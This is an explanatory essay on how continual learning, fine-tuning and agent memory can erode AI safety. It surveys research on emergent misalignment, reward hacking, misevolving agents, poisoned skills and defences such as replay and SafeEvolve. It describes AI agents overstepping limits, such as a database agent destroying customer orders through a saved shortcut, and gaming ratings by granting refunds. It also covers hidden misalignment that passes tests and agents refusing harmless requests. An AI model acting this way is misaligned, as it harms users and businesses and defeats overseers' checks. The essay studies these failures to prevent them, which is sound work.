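*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. These directions existed before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made misalignment worse,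 which is a concern for an agent that learns from many kinds of work.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how widely this happens. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on each of thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any question on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

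Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, takes up half of the remaining room and gives 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are doubtful. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. In Qwen, the fine-tuning method left important parts of 48 of the 64 layers untouched, which may explain its small shift. Each combination had only one training run.

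Deception changed more consistently, increasing at least slightly in every model and showing the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. The usual eight-question test could miss such changes. After training on insecure code, the models scored an average of 0.00 on that test, although discrimination had increased by 0.18 on the larger benchmark.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. This makes it hard to predict which updates will cause misalignment.

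Few developers would knowingly train a database agent on malicious examples, but Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking, including in production training environments, led to emergent misalignment. A model rewarded for deliberately broken tool calls may therefore also learn to misbehave in other ways. Cursor reports no wider misbehaviour after either of Composer's hacks, and it is not yet known whether such mild cheating can cause it.

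*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers lose control over which tasks an agent learns from once it learns mainly on the job. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work it gets. The essay compares this to people becoming less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours.

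### How harmless training erases safe behaviour

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can also damage a model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA2-7B, a safety-trained model, gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests (the attack success rate) after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and to 46.4% after fine-tuning on code.

This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones. A loss is a measure of a model's errors, and its gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase those errors fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_task be the gradient of the loss on the new work, g_safe the gradient of the loss on safety examples, and η the size of the step. Then

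change in weights = −η g_task

change in safety loss ≈ −η (g_safe · g_task)

If the task and safety gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the task also reduces safety errors. A negative dot product means the gradients point in opposing directions, so each step that improves the task makes the model less safe. Training doesn't correct this because the data contains no safety examples.

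Just after thorough safety training, g_safe is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage. But the formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance the weights move, and the weights keep moving. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that describes a "safety basin", a region of weights within which a model stays safe. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of this region. Several harmless updates in a row may therefore mean only that the model hasn't reached the edge yet.

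Bach and colleagues also tested which examples do the most damage. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with examples near the median.

The large gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, where the model would naturally have written more. For the database agent, these examples might be bare delete commands, without the explanation it normally writes first.

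Filtering out examples with large gradients protects safety without any special safety data. But a large gradient also marks an example the model has a lot to learn from, such as a command for an unfamiliar type of database. In tests, keeping only the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than when keeping examples with gradients near the median.

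### Safety training that lasts longer

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suspect that safety training is fragile partly because it teaches stock phrases. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps.

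The gradients were also similar in size for a fixed refusal (58.6) and an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), but much smaller for a natural reply to the specific request (7.3). Zhang and colleagues infer that a fixed refusal is an "outlier", poorly connected to the rest of the model's language and therefore easy to overwrite.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with replies that explain why the particular request is harmful. Another model writes these replies. If that model tends to give stock refusals, they first weaken this tendency by training the model briefly on 100 harmful examples and removing a direction linked to refusal from its activations.

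They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They then continued with 10,000 ordinary instructions and no safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful replies to a standard set of 520 harmful requests, before and after this second stage:

| Model | Stock refusals | A chat model's usual replies | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
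| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST gives the lowest final rate of harmful replies for all three models, but more than half of the replies are still harmful. Its advantage comes partly from a lower starting rate. On Qwen, the rate rises more with NEST (30 points) than with stock refusals (26 points). The clearest evidence that NEST's effect lasts longer comes from Llama, including a separate test in which Zhang and colleagues continued training on mathematics. In that test, refusals of harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST.

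They also tried a version based on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.2% after NEST to 71.3% after the subsequent training on ordinary instructions. With standard preference pairs, it rose from 0.1% to 75.4%. A nearly perfect safety test result therefore did not predict how the model would behave after one harmless-looking update.

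NEST barely increased refusals of harmless requests (9.6%, compared with 9.2% for stock refusals). However, 5.2% of its replies went along with a harmful request and gave highly specific detail, compared with 4.0% for stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues found no usable harmful detail in the replies that did refuse, so the explanations don't appear to leak information. All of these models are small, and the tests use chat requests. Teaching the database agent to explain why a particular table must stay, instead of replying "deletion not permitted", seems sensible but is untested.

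### Methods of prevention

The other main ways to protect safe behaviour change the training process itself.

With **replay**, the developer mixes examples of safe behaviour into every update, which brings g_safe back into the training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while the models learned code generation, German summarisation and science questions one after another. They added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. The training minimised

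L = L_task + β L_replay + α D

L_replay is the error on the supplied safe answers. D measures how far the model's outputs on the same examples have moved from those of the original model. Setting α or β to zero removes the corresponding term.

With supplied answers alone, Mistral's attack success rate averaged 51.1 points below the original model's, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the extra refusals. The database agent would have the same problem if it refused to delete tables that are safe to delete, or sent them all back to the engineer.

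**Penalising divergence** from a reference model discourages the new version from behaving differently without a good reason. In reinforcement learning, the usual objective is to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π_new ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π_new − log π_ref over the new model's outputs. Here π_new and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an output. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference.

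Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's D is similar to this penalty. Used alone on Mistral, it reduced attack success by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by only 5.1. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a similar method kept attack success below 2% for LLaMA2-7B and lowered task performance by less than 2 points. The results probably differ because of the original models, since matching the original model's outputs preserves its faults as well as its caution.

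The reference should be a version that has passed a full trial, because small changes can still add up over a year if each week's version is only kept close to the previous week's. Cursor used a KL penalty to train Composer 2 and warns that a common way of estimating the penalty becomes extremely noisy when the model being trained is far from the reference, which is when the penalty matters most.

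The penalty is also an average, so rare situations barely affect it. Suppose the agent's probability of deleting an essential table rises from 1% to 99% in 1 situation out of 10,000. This adds only about 0.00045 to the average divergence, which a slight gain in reward elsewhere could easily outweigh.

**Restricting which parameters change** is another option. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. It takes little compute, but it isn't a safety measure in itself. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA throughout, and models trained only on the tasks still became more harmful. Domingues and colleagues note that even the smallest LoRA updates can cause emergent misalignment.

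It is more effective to restrict the direction of the change. A method called A-GEM compares the task gradient with a gradient g_mem from stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g_task − [(g_task · g_mem) / (g_mem · g_mem)] g_mem

The result is at right angles to g_mem, so a small step no longer increases the loss on the stored examples. *Unforgotten Safety* found attack success below 2% and a performance loss of less than 2 points with this method too. The method needs a second gradient calculation at each update and a set of good safety examples.

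Restricting the gradient can still fail to prevent misalignment. In the persona experiments, keeping the harmful directions out of the model's activations prevented emergent misalignment, but applying the same restriction to the weight gradient made no difference.

**Constrained reinforcement learning** separates harm from usefulness, so that the agent can't make up for a destroyed table by finishing more tasks. It uses a reward r, a cost c for harm and a limit d:

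maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Training maximises E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), where r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the limit on the average cost. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues describe, applies this principle using separate models to score helpfulness and harm.

Zhang and colleagues used those scoring models to select the training pairs for NEST, but did not enforce the constraint during training. Vicuna-7B's share of harmful replies fell to 3.5%, compared with 7.6% for standard pairs. After further training without either scoring model, the rates rose to 45.8% and 48.5%, respectively. A developer would therefore have to apply the constraint during every update and maintain a second scoring model, which the agent may also learn to exploit.

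Bach and colleagues considered requiring the loss of safety after every update to stay below a fixed limit. They concluded that this is hard to enforce directly because measuring safety takes a lot of resources and doesn't show which examples caused the loss.

Training also pushes less hard for caution when harm is rare, because λ falls in weeks when the measured cost is zero. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 70% of weeks would contain no bad deletion. The developer needs simulated failures to keep λ from falling in those weeks. A limit on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, would suit rare disasters better than a limit on the average cost, but it needs even more simulated failures.

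**Repeated character training** means training the model again before each release on examples of the values and conduct its developer wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount every day for agents whose weights change in use. This proposal has no measured results. It would add training to every cycle, and the developer would have to run the release tests afterwards because character training also changes the weights.

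A small amount of corrective training may not be enough to realign a misaligned model. Rao and colleagues found that the rapid recovery some earlier studies seemed to show largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which common corrective methods hid the misalignment, so that models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

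Combining replay with a divergence penalty would be reasonable for the database agent. Each weekly update could include examples of dangerous deletions alongside similar harmless ones, and penalize moving away from the last version that passed a full trial. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, combining the two reduced the needless refusals that replay caused, although on Mistral it also lost some of the protection. The agent would still need a guardrail outside the model, which weight updates don't change, though some guardrails also learn (see "Turning an observed failure into a lasting correction").

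Replay also requires the engineers to know what to protect. They can include the finance department's table in the safety examples only if someone has already discovered that the quarterly report needs it.

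## Learning through memory, notes and skills

An agent can also become less safe through its notes, even if its weights never change. Suppose the database agent has to empty a table of expired promotions on a test server. The database rejects the command because other tables refer to this one, so the agent adds an option that empties those tables too. This does no harm because the company rebuilds the test server from a fresh copy every night. The agent then saves a note to use the option whenever that error appears.

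Three weeks later, the agent gets the same error on a live server, retrieves the note and proposes the same command. The engineer, who has 58 seconds to review the request, sees that it would empty a table of expired promotions and approves it. The command also deletes the customer orders, because on this server the orders table refers to the promotions.

### How the lesson went wrong

The problem began when the agent wrote the note and left out that the option was safe only because the server was disposable. Instructions to omit task-specific names, like those in *Routed Continual Learning*, make this omission more likely. Many agents also save any attempt that ended well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that write "successful" trajectories into long-term memory and later retrieve them by semantic similarity (closeness in meaning) to the new task.

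Such a search finds the note because the error is the same on both servers. The search doesn't check whether the server is live. The scaffold then places the note in the context beside the standing instructions, and the model follows the note. The command runs without an error, so the agent counts the job as another success.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, treat writing, retrieving and following an unsafe procedure as separate gates. For a single note,

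P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(harm, if retrieved)

so a control that reliably blocks any one of these steps prevents the harm. If none does, one note can matter a great deal. Should it lead to data loss in just 5 of a day's 500 irreversible actions, the agent's failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 overnight.

### Agents that became less cautious

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that takes a harmful direction nobody intended. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies, with no change to the model's weights, lowered the share of requests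 it refused from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded at the remaining quarter.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of past actions and customer ratings followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance to a person who had been shot, and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe.

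This kind of change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, the agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score collapsed at round 60, apparently because of this one rewarded mistake. The score came from only ten test requests every ten rounds, so its exact course is uncertain.

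A natural suspicion is that something harmful must have got into the memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by letting agents based on seven models build up memories from harmless web and household tasks only. Afterwards all seven carried out more harmful requests. The researchers also ran a control on five of the models, in which they removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks that three of the models carried out:

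| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

Extra length alone had little effect, so the content of the memories caused the change. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents even less safe. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most of the memories contained steps for completing a task, which almost never cover when to stop.

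Part of the effect comes from greater competence rather than less caution, though it still matters for safety. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it would previously have failed.

### Harm during ordinary work

The database agent rarely receives malicious requests, so its owner needs to know whether bad lessons make it cause harm when nobody asks it to. Mao and colleagues tested this with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence were half malicious and half related but harmless, and the agent updated its library of skills after every three tasks. The researchers then erased everything except the library and gave the agent the last three tasks, all harmless, in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using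 the same underlying model.

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm in that session. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%.

That is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to reduce safety. They measured how agents respond to harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues measured harm in response to harmless ones. Harmless experience seems to make agents more compliant without often making them dangerous in ordinary work.

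The shortcut from the test server falls between these cases because it was a bad lesson from an innocent task. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied such lessons by building a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records, and having it learn from ordinary requests for speed or completeness. In one example, feedback on an early task made the assistant include more detail, and it later shared access information with a recipient who didn't need it.

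Across all the candidate safety tests, the assistants that had learned failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while unchanged copies failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). The difference suggests that ordinary learning makes assistants somewhat less safe, but the researchers were searching for failures, so neither figure estimates how often such an assistant would fail in normal use. In the 720 tests the researchers kept, the assistants that had learned failed 316 and the unchanged copies failed none. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only tests that the unchanged copy had passed.

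Skills often make an agent both more useful and more dangerous. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A company that chose its memory system by productivity alone would miss the increase in harm.

### Tools and workflows

Agents also learn by writing programs for themselves. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second was similar but had a hidden security problem, such as an archive built to place files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent reused a sound tool but left out a check.

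Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to adopt the altered software in only 7.3% of cases. With an explicit instruction to check for safety first, this rate rose to 69%.

Changing an agent's workflow, the arrangement of steps it follows, can cause harm even when each step looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to optimize a coding agent's workflow for performance. The resulting workflow made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. The share of harmful requests the agent carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, because the combining step favored the most complete answer, which for a harmful request tends to be the most harmful one. A human reviewer would probably have approved the new workflow.

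### Poisoned memories and defences against them

An attacker can also plant a bad lesson without access to the memory store, because an agent that reads web pages, emails and other people's messages may save a claim or procedure from any of them. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker supplied only the malicious tasks and never saw the library. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, three such tasks raised harm in the new session from 16% to 35%, and adding six more raised it only to 41%. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates didn't weaken the lesson.

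Poisoned memory is harder to catch than an ordinary malicious instruction, because the text that caused the problem is gone by the time the harm occurs. A monitor that reads the later session finds a harmless request and an agent following its own saved procedure. Reading the procedure may not help either. When an AI judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, the average was about 4 out of 5 in most combinations.

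The simplest defence is to tell the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. With this instruction, Shao and colleagues' coding agent carried out 13.1% of harmful requests instead of 20.6%, still far above the original 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests also improved safety, but made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Mao and colleagues' own defence, SafeEvolve, works when the agent writes a skill and again when it uses one:

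1. When the agent proposes a skill, a separate critic reads it together with its lineage, the record of where it came from, how it has changed and what happened when the agent used it. The critic scores the risk and marks unsafe passages.
2. An editor can delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general. It can't add text.
3. In later tasks, the system prefers skills that are useful and low in risk.
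4. After a harmful outcome, the system adds one to a harm count for every skill the agent had retrieved, and retires a skill when its count or risk gets too high.

A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, also replays harmless tasks to check that an edited skill still works, and puts doubtful skills in a reversible quarantine before retiring them. The researchers compared both with other defences on the agent OpenClaw:

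| Defence | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper (a separate watcher and other guards) | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |

Each figure comes from 150 tests, so the harm rates of 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.3% correspond to six, seven and eight failures, which are too close to show which of the three defences prevents the most harm. SecureClaw achieved its result without making the agent less useful, so SafeEvolve's loss of usefulness looks hard to justify by its harm rate alone. SafeEvolve's advantage is that the agent retrieves far fewer unsafe skills, which matters if the guardrails around the agent later fail. None of the results comes close to showing the low rates that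 the database company needs, because even 150 tests without a failure would show only that the rate is below 2%.

### Agents that became safer during a session

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They wrote 400 harmful requests for agents in 16 settings, including banking, email and database management. Each agent received each request after completing 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. All seven models they tested were least safe at the start. After 20 tasks, the share of harmful requests they handled safely was 9 to 52 percentage points higher. Three of the models show the range:

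| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

Completing 20 ordinary tasks improved agents' safety by an average of 23 points on one existing safety benchmark and 8 points on another. Sun and colleagues recommend that agents complete five to ten such tasks at the start of each session, before users can access the agents.

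To find the cause, the researchers replaced parts of the session history. Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate still rose from 24% to 75% when they kept the real requests and emptied the replies, but only to 26% when they kept the real replies and replaced the requests with random text. A series of ordinary requests therefore seems to matter most, though not for every model, since Qwen3.5-9B gained 20 points with random text in place of the requests. They suggest that the requests gradually activate a more careful "agent persona", which fits the data but remains a hypothesis.

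Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look, because an agent that has stopped acting can't do much harm. When the researchers replaced the replies with agreeable filler text, Llama-3.3-70B reached 86%, compared with 62% with its real replies. But filler also taught some models to stop using tools, and Qwen3-4B's score on a test of tool use fell from 84% to 66%. With real replies, usefulness hardly changed, so reduced tool use doesn't explain the main result.

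### Why memory and session history may differ

Sun and colleagues left the complete session history in the context, while the agents in the misevolution experiments saw short lessons that a model had extracted from earlier work. Such lessons keep the procedure but mostly leave out the requests, and the requests made most of the agents safer. The lessons also come mainly from successes, so they rarely include an example of an agent stopping.

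Retrieval adds to the difference. A memory system retrieves lessons that resemble the current request, so an agent asked to do something harmful gets advice on how to carry out that type of action. The earlier tasks in Sun and colleagues' sessions used the same tools as the harmful request, but the researchers picked them at random.

This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the content of memories matters and their length doesn't. It is untested, because none of these experiments combined a long session with accumulated memory. Sun and colleagues used only open-weight models, most of them small. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite work in which users eventually broke the guardrails during long sessions, so a long history doesn't always help.

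The database company could test both effects by giving the same dangerous requests to four copies of its agent: a fresh one, one that has completed 20 tasks, one with its notes, and one with both. A warm-up of harmless read-only queries requires few resources and may be worth adopting if it helps. However, it wouldn't have saved the customer orders, because the request in that case was harmless and the agent couldn't have learned from any number of earlier tasks that its note came from a test server.

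### Could values spread, or goals change?

The experiments so far concern habits and procedures. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent's values could change too, and could pass from one agent to another through shared memory.

The essay's argument about spread, which comes from Alex Mallen, relies on selection. If a few of the many agents sharing a memory come to value long-term influence, they have a reason to write notes that would give later agents the same values. Other agents have no matching reason to spread theirs, so over time the shared memory would fill with the values most likely to cause trouble. This requires some agent to acquire such values, act on them, and escape notice while doing so.

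The observed cases are much more limited. The essay cites reports of "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in long conversations. In character, the chatbots persuaded users to start the personas in other chats and to post texts that would recreate them, so the personas needed human help to spread. Coding agents that share an instruction file already have a direct way to pass on values, but the essay gives no case of this happening. Procedures, however, could spread easily through shared notes. If forty copies of the database agent shared theirs, the shortcut would reach all forty at once.

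Reflection might also change an agent's goals. To plan well, an agent must sometimes ask whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and it might begin to question larger goals too. Conflicting instructions could prompt this. For example, the database agent must keep disks from filling up but also avoid losing data. It might resolve the conflict by deciding that its true purpose is to keep the databases running, and that rules about old records are only a means to that end. The essay calls this value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for reinterpreting many particular values as cases of one simpler value. A person who moves from everyday morality to utilitarianism does something similar. The result may be an improvement or a disaster. If the agent has persistent memory, its conclusion carries over into later sessions.

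One objection is that agents can think about methods without going on to think about ultimate goals, particularly if developers train them not to question their instructions. Another is that good character training may give an agent values that survive reflection. If agents record their conclusions in plain language, monitors can also catch a worrying change early. The essay itself expresses this hope, and it acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view of how much agents will reflect on their goals.

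The misevolution experiments provide little support for these arguments. The customer-service agent that began giving refunds was repeating what had earned a high rating, and the account contains no sign that it had reconsidered its purpose. For a company deciding how to run an agent today, the demonstrated problem is that agents copy earlier procedures.

### Controlling what the agent remembers

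If the note about the shortcut had recorded where it came from, a simple check could have blocked the shortcut on the live server. A useful provenance record includes the server, the task, the date, the person or document that supplied the information, and any older notes it builds on. The software should fill in these fields rather than rely on the agent, which left out the important condition.

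Reviewing notes before the agent can use them is easier than reviewing its actions. The database agent takes 3,500 irreversible actions a week but saves perhaps 100 notes. An engineer who spent five minutes on each note would need just over eight hours a week. The best question for her to ask about a note is what had to be true for its procedure to work. She could then restrict the shortcut to test servers, as SafeEvolve's editor narrows a rule. She would still miss some bad notes, because unsafe steps can look legitimate.

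The agent must not be able to edit the criteria for this review. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a test can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for accepting updates may itself have changed.

Notes should also expire. *Operating Agents*, a series of essays for builders, gives the example of a support agent that answers a refund question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday because it relies on an outdated policy. But notes shouldn't all expire after the same amount of time. If the database agent's note that the finance department needs a certain table expired after 30 days, it would be gone before the next quarterly report. Permission to do something dangerous should expire quickly, while a warning should last until someone removes it.

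Giving each user a separate memory keeps one customer's private data, or an attacker's planted advice, from reaching other users. But in Das and colleagues' tests, assistants carried information and permissions into the wrong settings even though all the records belonged to a single user. The database company should therefore also keep separate memories for test and live servers, and move a note from one to the other only after review. The drawback is that agents will sometimes have to learn the same thing twice.

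Finally, someone has to delete bad notes. According to the survey, controls that act during a task can stop an action but usually leave the memory that led to it. If a guardrail had blocked the command on the live server, the agent would have kept its note and proposed the command again. Deletion has to cover every note and skill derived from the bad one, which is another use for provenance. It also has to happen before the next weekly training run, because once the developer trains on work that followed the note, deleting the note no longer removes the habit.

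When Mao and colleagues switched off retirement, the part of SafeEvolve that removes skills, the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often (17.3% instead of 8.7%) but completed more harmless tasks (60.7% instead of 40.7%).

### Text or weights

Most of these controls require lessons that an engineer can read and remove one at a time, so the lessons can't be stored in the model's weights. Some systems that store memories outside the weights are also unsuitable, because they keep them as lists of numbers that people can't read.

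Engineers can't always predict a lesson's effect by reading it, so they also have to test it. The strategies that nearly halved the refusal rate in Shao and colleagues' study came from ordinary programming work, and the workflow that made harmful answers more common looked innocuous.

Learning through text also sets no firm limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change. When Shao and colleagues let models train themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, whereas the customer-service agent's memory caused a sudden collapse. A weekly test might catch a gradual decline in time, but not a sudden collapse. However, if an agent's weights are frozen, removing its notes restores the agent that its developer tested.

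Damage to the weights is hard to undo without restoring an earlier version. After one model had trained itself, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Text has a disadvantage too, because if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent or an attacker can copy them and start another agent like it without stealing any weights.

The main argument against relying on text is that it limits performance. The essay on continual learning quotes Steven Byrnes on what it would take for an AI to do what humanity has done over thousands of years, inventing new fields and building others on top of them. He doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he argues, they will have to keep updating their weights, because models cope badly with large bodies of connected ideas that were not in their training data. Centuries of new knowledge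 would also not fit in a context window.

That may be right about mathematics or cancer research, where, according to the essay, companies might use freely changing weights internally and release only tested snapshots. Competition from open-weight models could push them to release more. Most jobs need much less. The database agent has to learn which tables matter, who uses them and which servers are live. All of this fits in notes, although the memory failures in Continual Learning Bench show that current agents manage such notes poorly.

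The company can measure what its weekly weight updates add by running last quarter's weights with this week's notes and comparing the results with those from the current weights. If the difference is small, it could freeze the weights for months at a time. A 60-day trial would then finish on the weights it started with, and the engineers would need to check only the notes.

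## Searching for rare failures before release

Even a 60-day trial on frozen weights covers only the situations that come up during it. Before release, the company can look for failures by putting the agent into dangerous situations on copies of its databases, where a bad deletion does no harm. This finds failures much faster than waiting for them, but makes it harder to estimate how often they would occur in real work.

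### Why random tests miss the tail

An agent's failure rate p depends on which situations it meets and what it does in each:

p = sum over all situations s of P(s) × P(failure in s)

An agent that deletes database tables could make a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 deletions for two very different reasons. It may always mishandle tables like the finance department's, which account for 1 deletion in 10,000. Or it may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the wrong table name in any deletion. A random test of 500 deletions would probably miss either fault. Engineers need to test more varied situations to find the problem with the finance table. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, they need to run the same situation many times to catch a wrong table name.

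Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests to measure how repeating a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%, so the test with one answer per request would have shown no difference in safety between the two models.

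### Five ways to search

**Hazard-based scenarios** start from the list of harms the company drew up when it set its limits. Engineers work backwards from a harm to the conditions that would produce it. For example, an essential table is in danger if nothing has read it for months, its backup has failed, its name looks temporary and the disk is almost full. Each of these four conditions can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and running each combination 20 times takes 320 runs.

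Suppose the agent deletes the table in 12 of the 20 runs with all four conditions. That suggests a 60% chance of failure in this situation. To estimate how often such failures will happen, the company also needs to know how often the situation arises. If one in every 6,000 deletions in its logs involves such a table, the expected failure rate from this situation alone is 0.6/6,000, or 1 in 10,000 deletions. The estimate leaves out situations that nobody thought of, however common they are. Sun and colleagues found that agents were least safe at the start of a session, so the engineers should also run each scenario both in a new session and after some ordinary tasks.

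**Automated auditing** uses another model to invent the situations. The auditing model simulates the user and the servers, responds to the agent's actions, and tries again in a different way. A judge model then checks the trajectories for signs of harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version in which a model wrote 100,000 requests for each dangerous substance tested but did not respond to the answers.

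An auditor can produce thousands of situations overnight, but they reflect its own tendencies rather than the company's work. The judge also makes mistakes. If an audit covers 100,000 deletions and 10 of them are bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless deletions will add about 1,000 false alarms. Engineers would have to check all of these before reporting a failure rate. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge doesn't detect.

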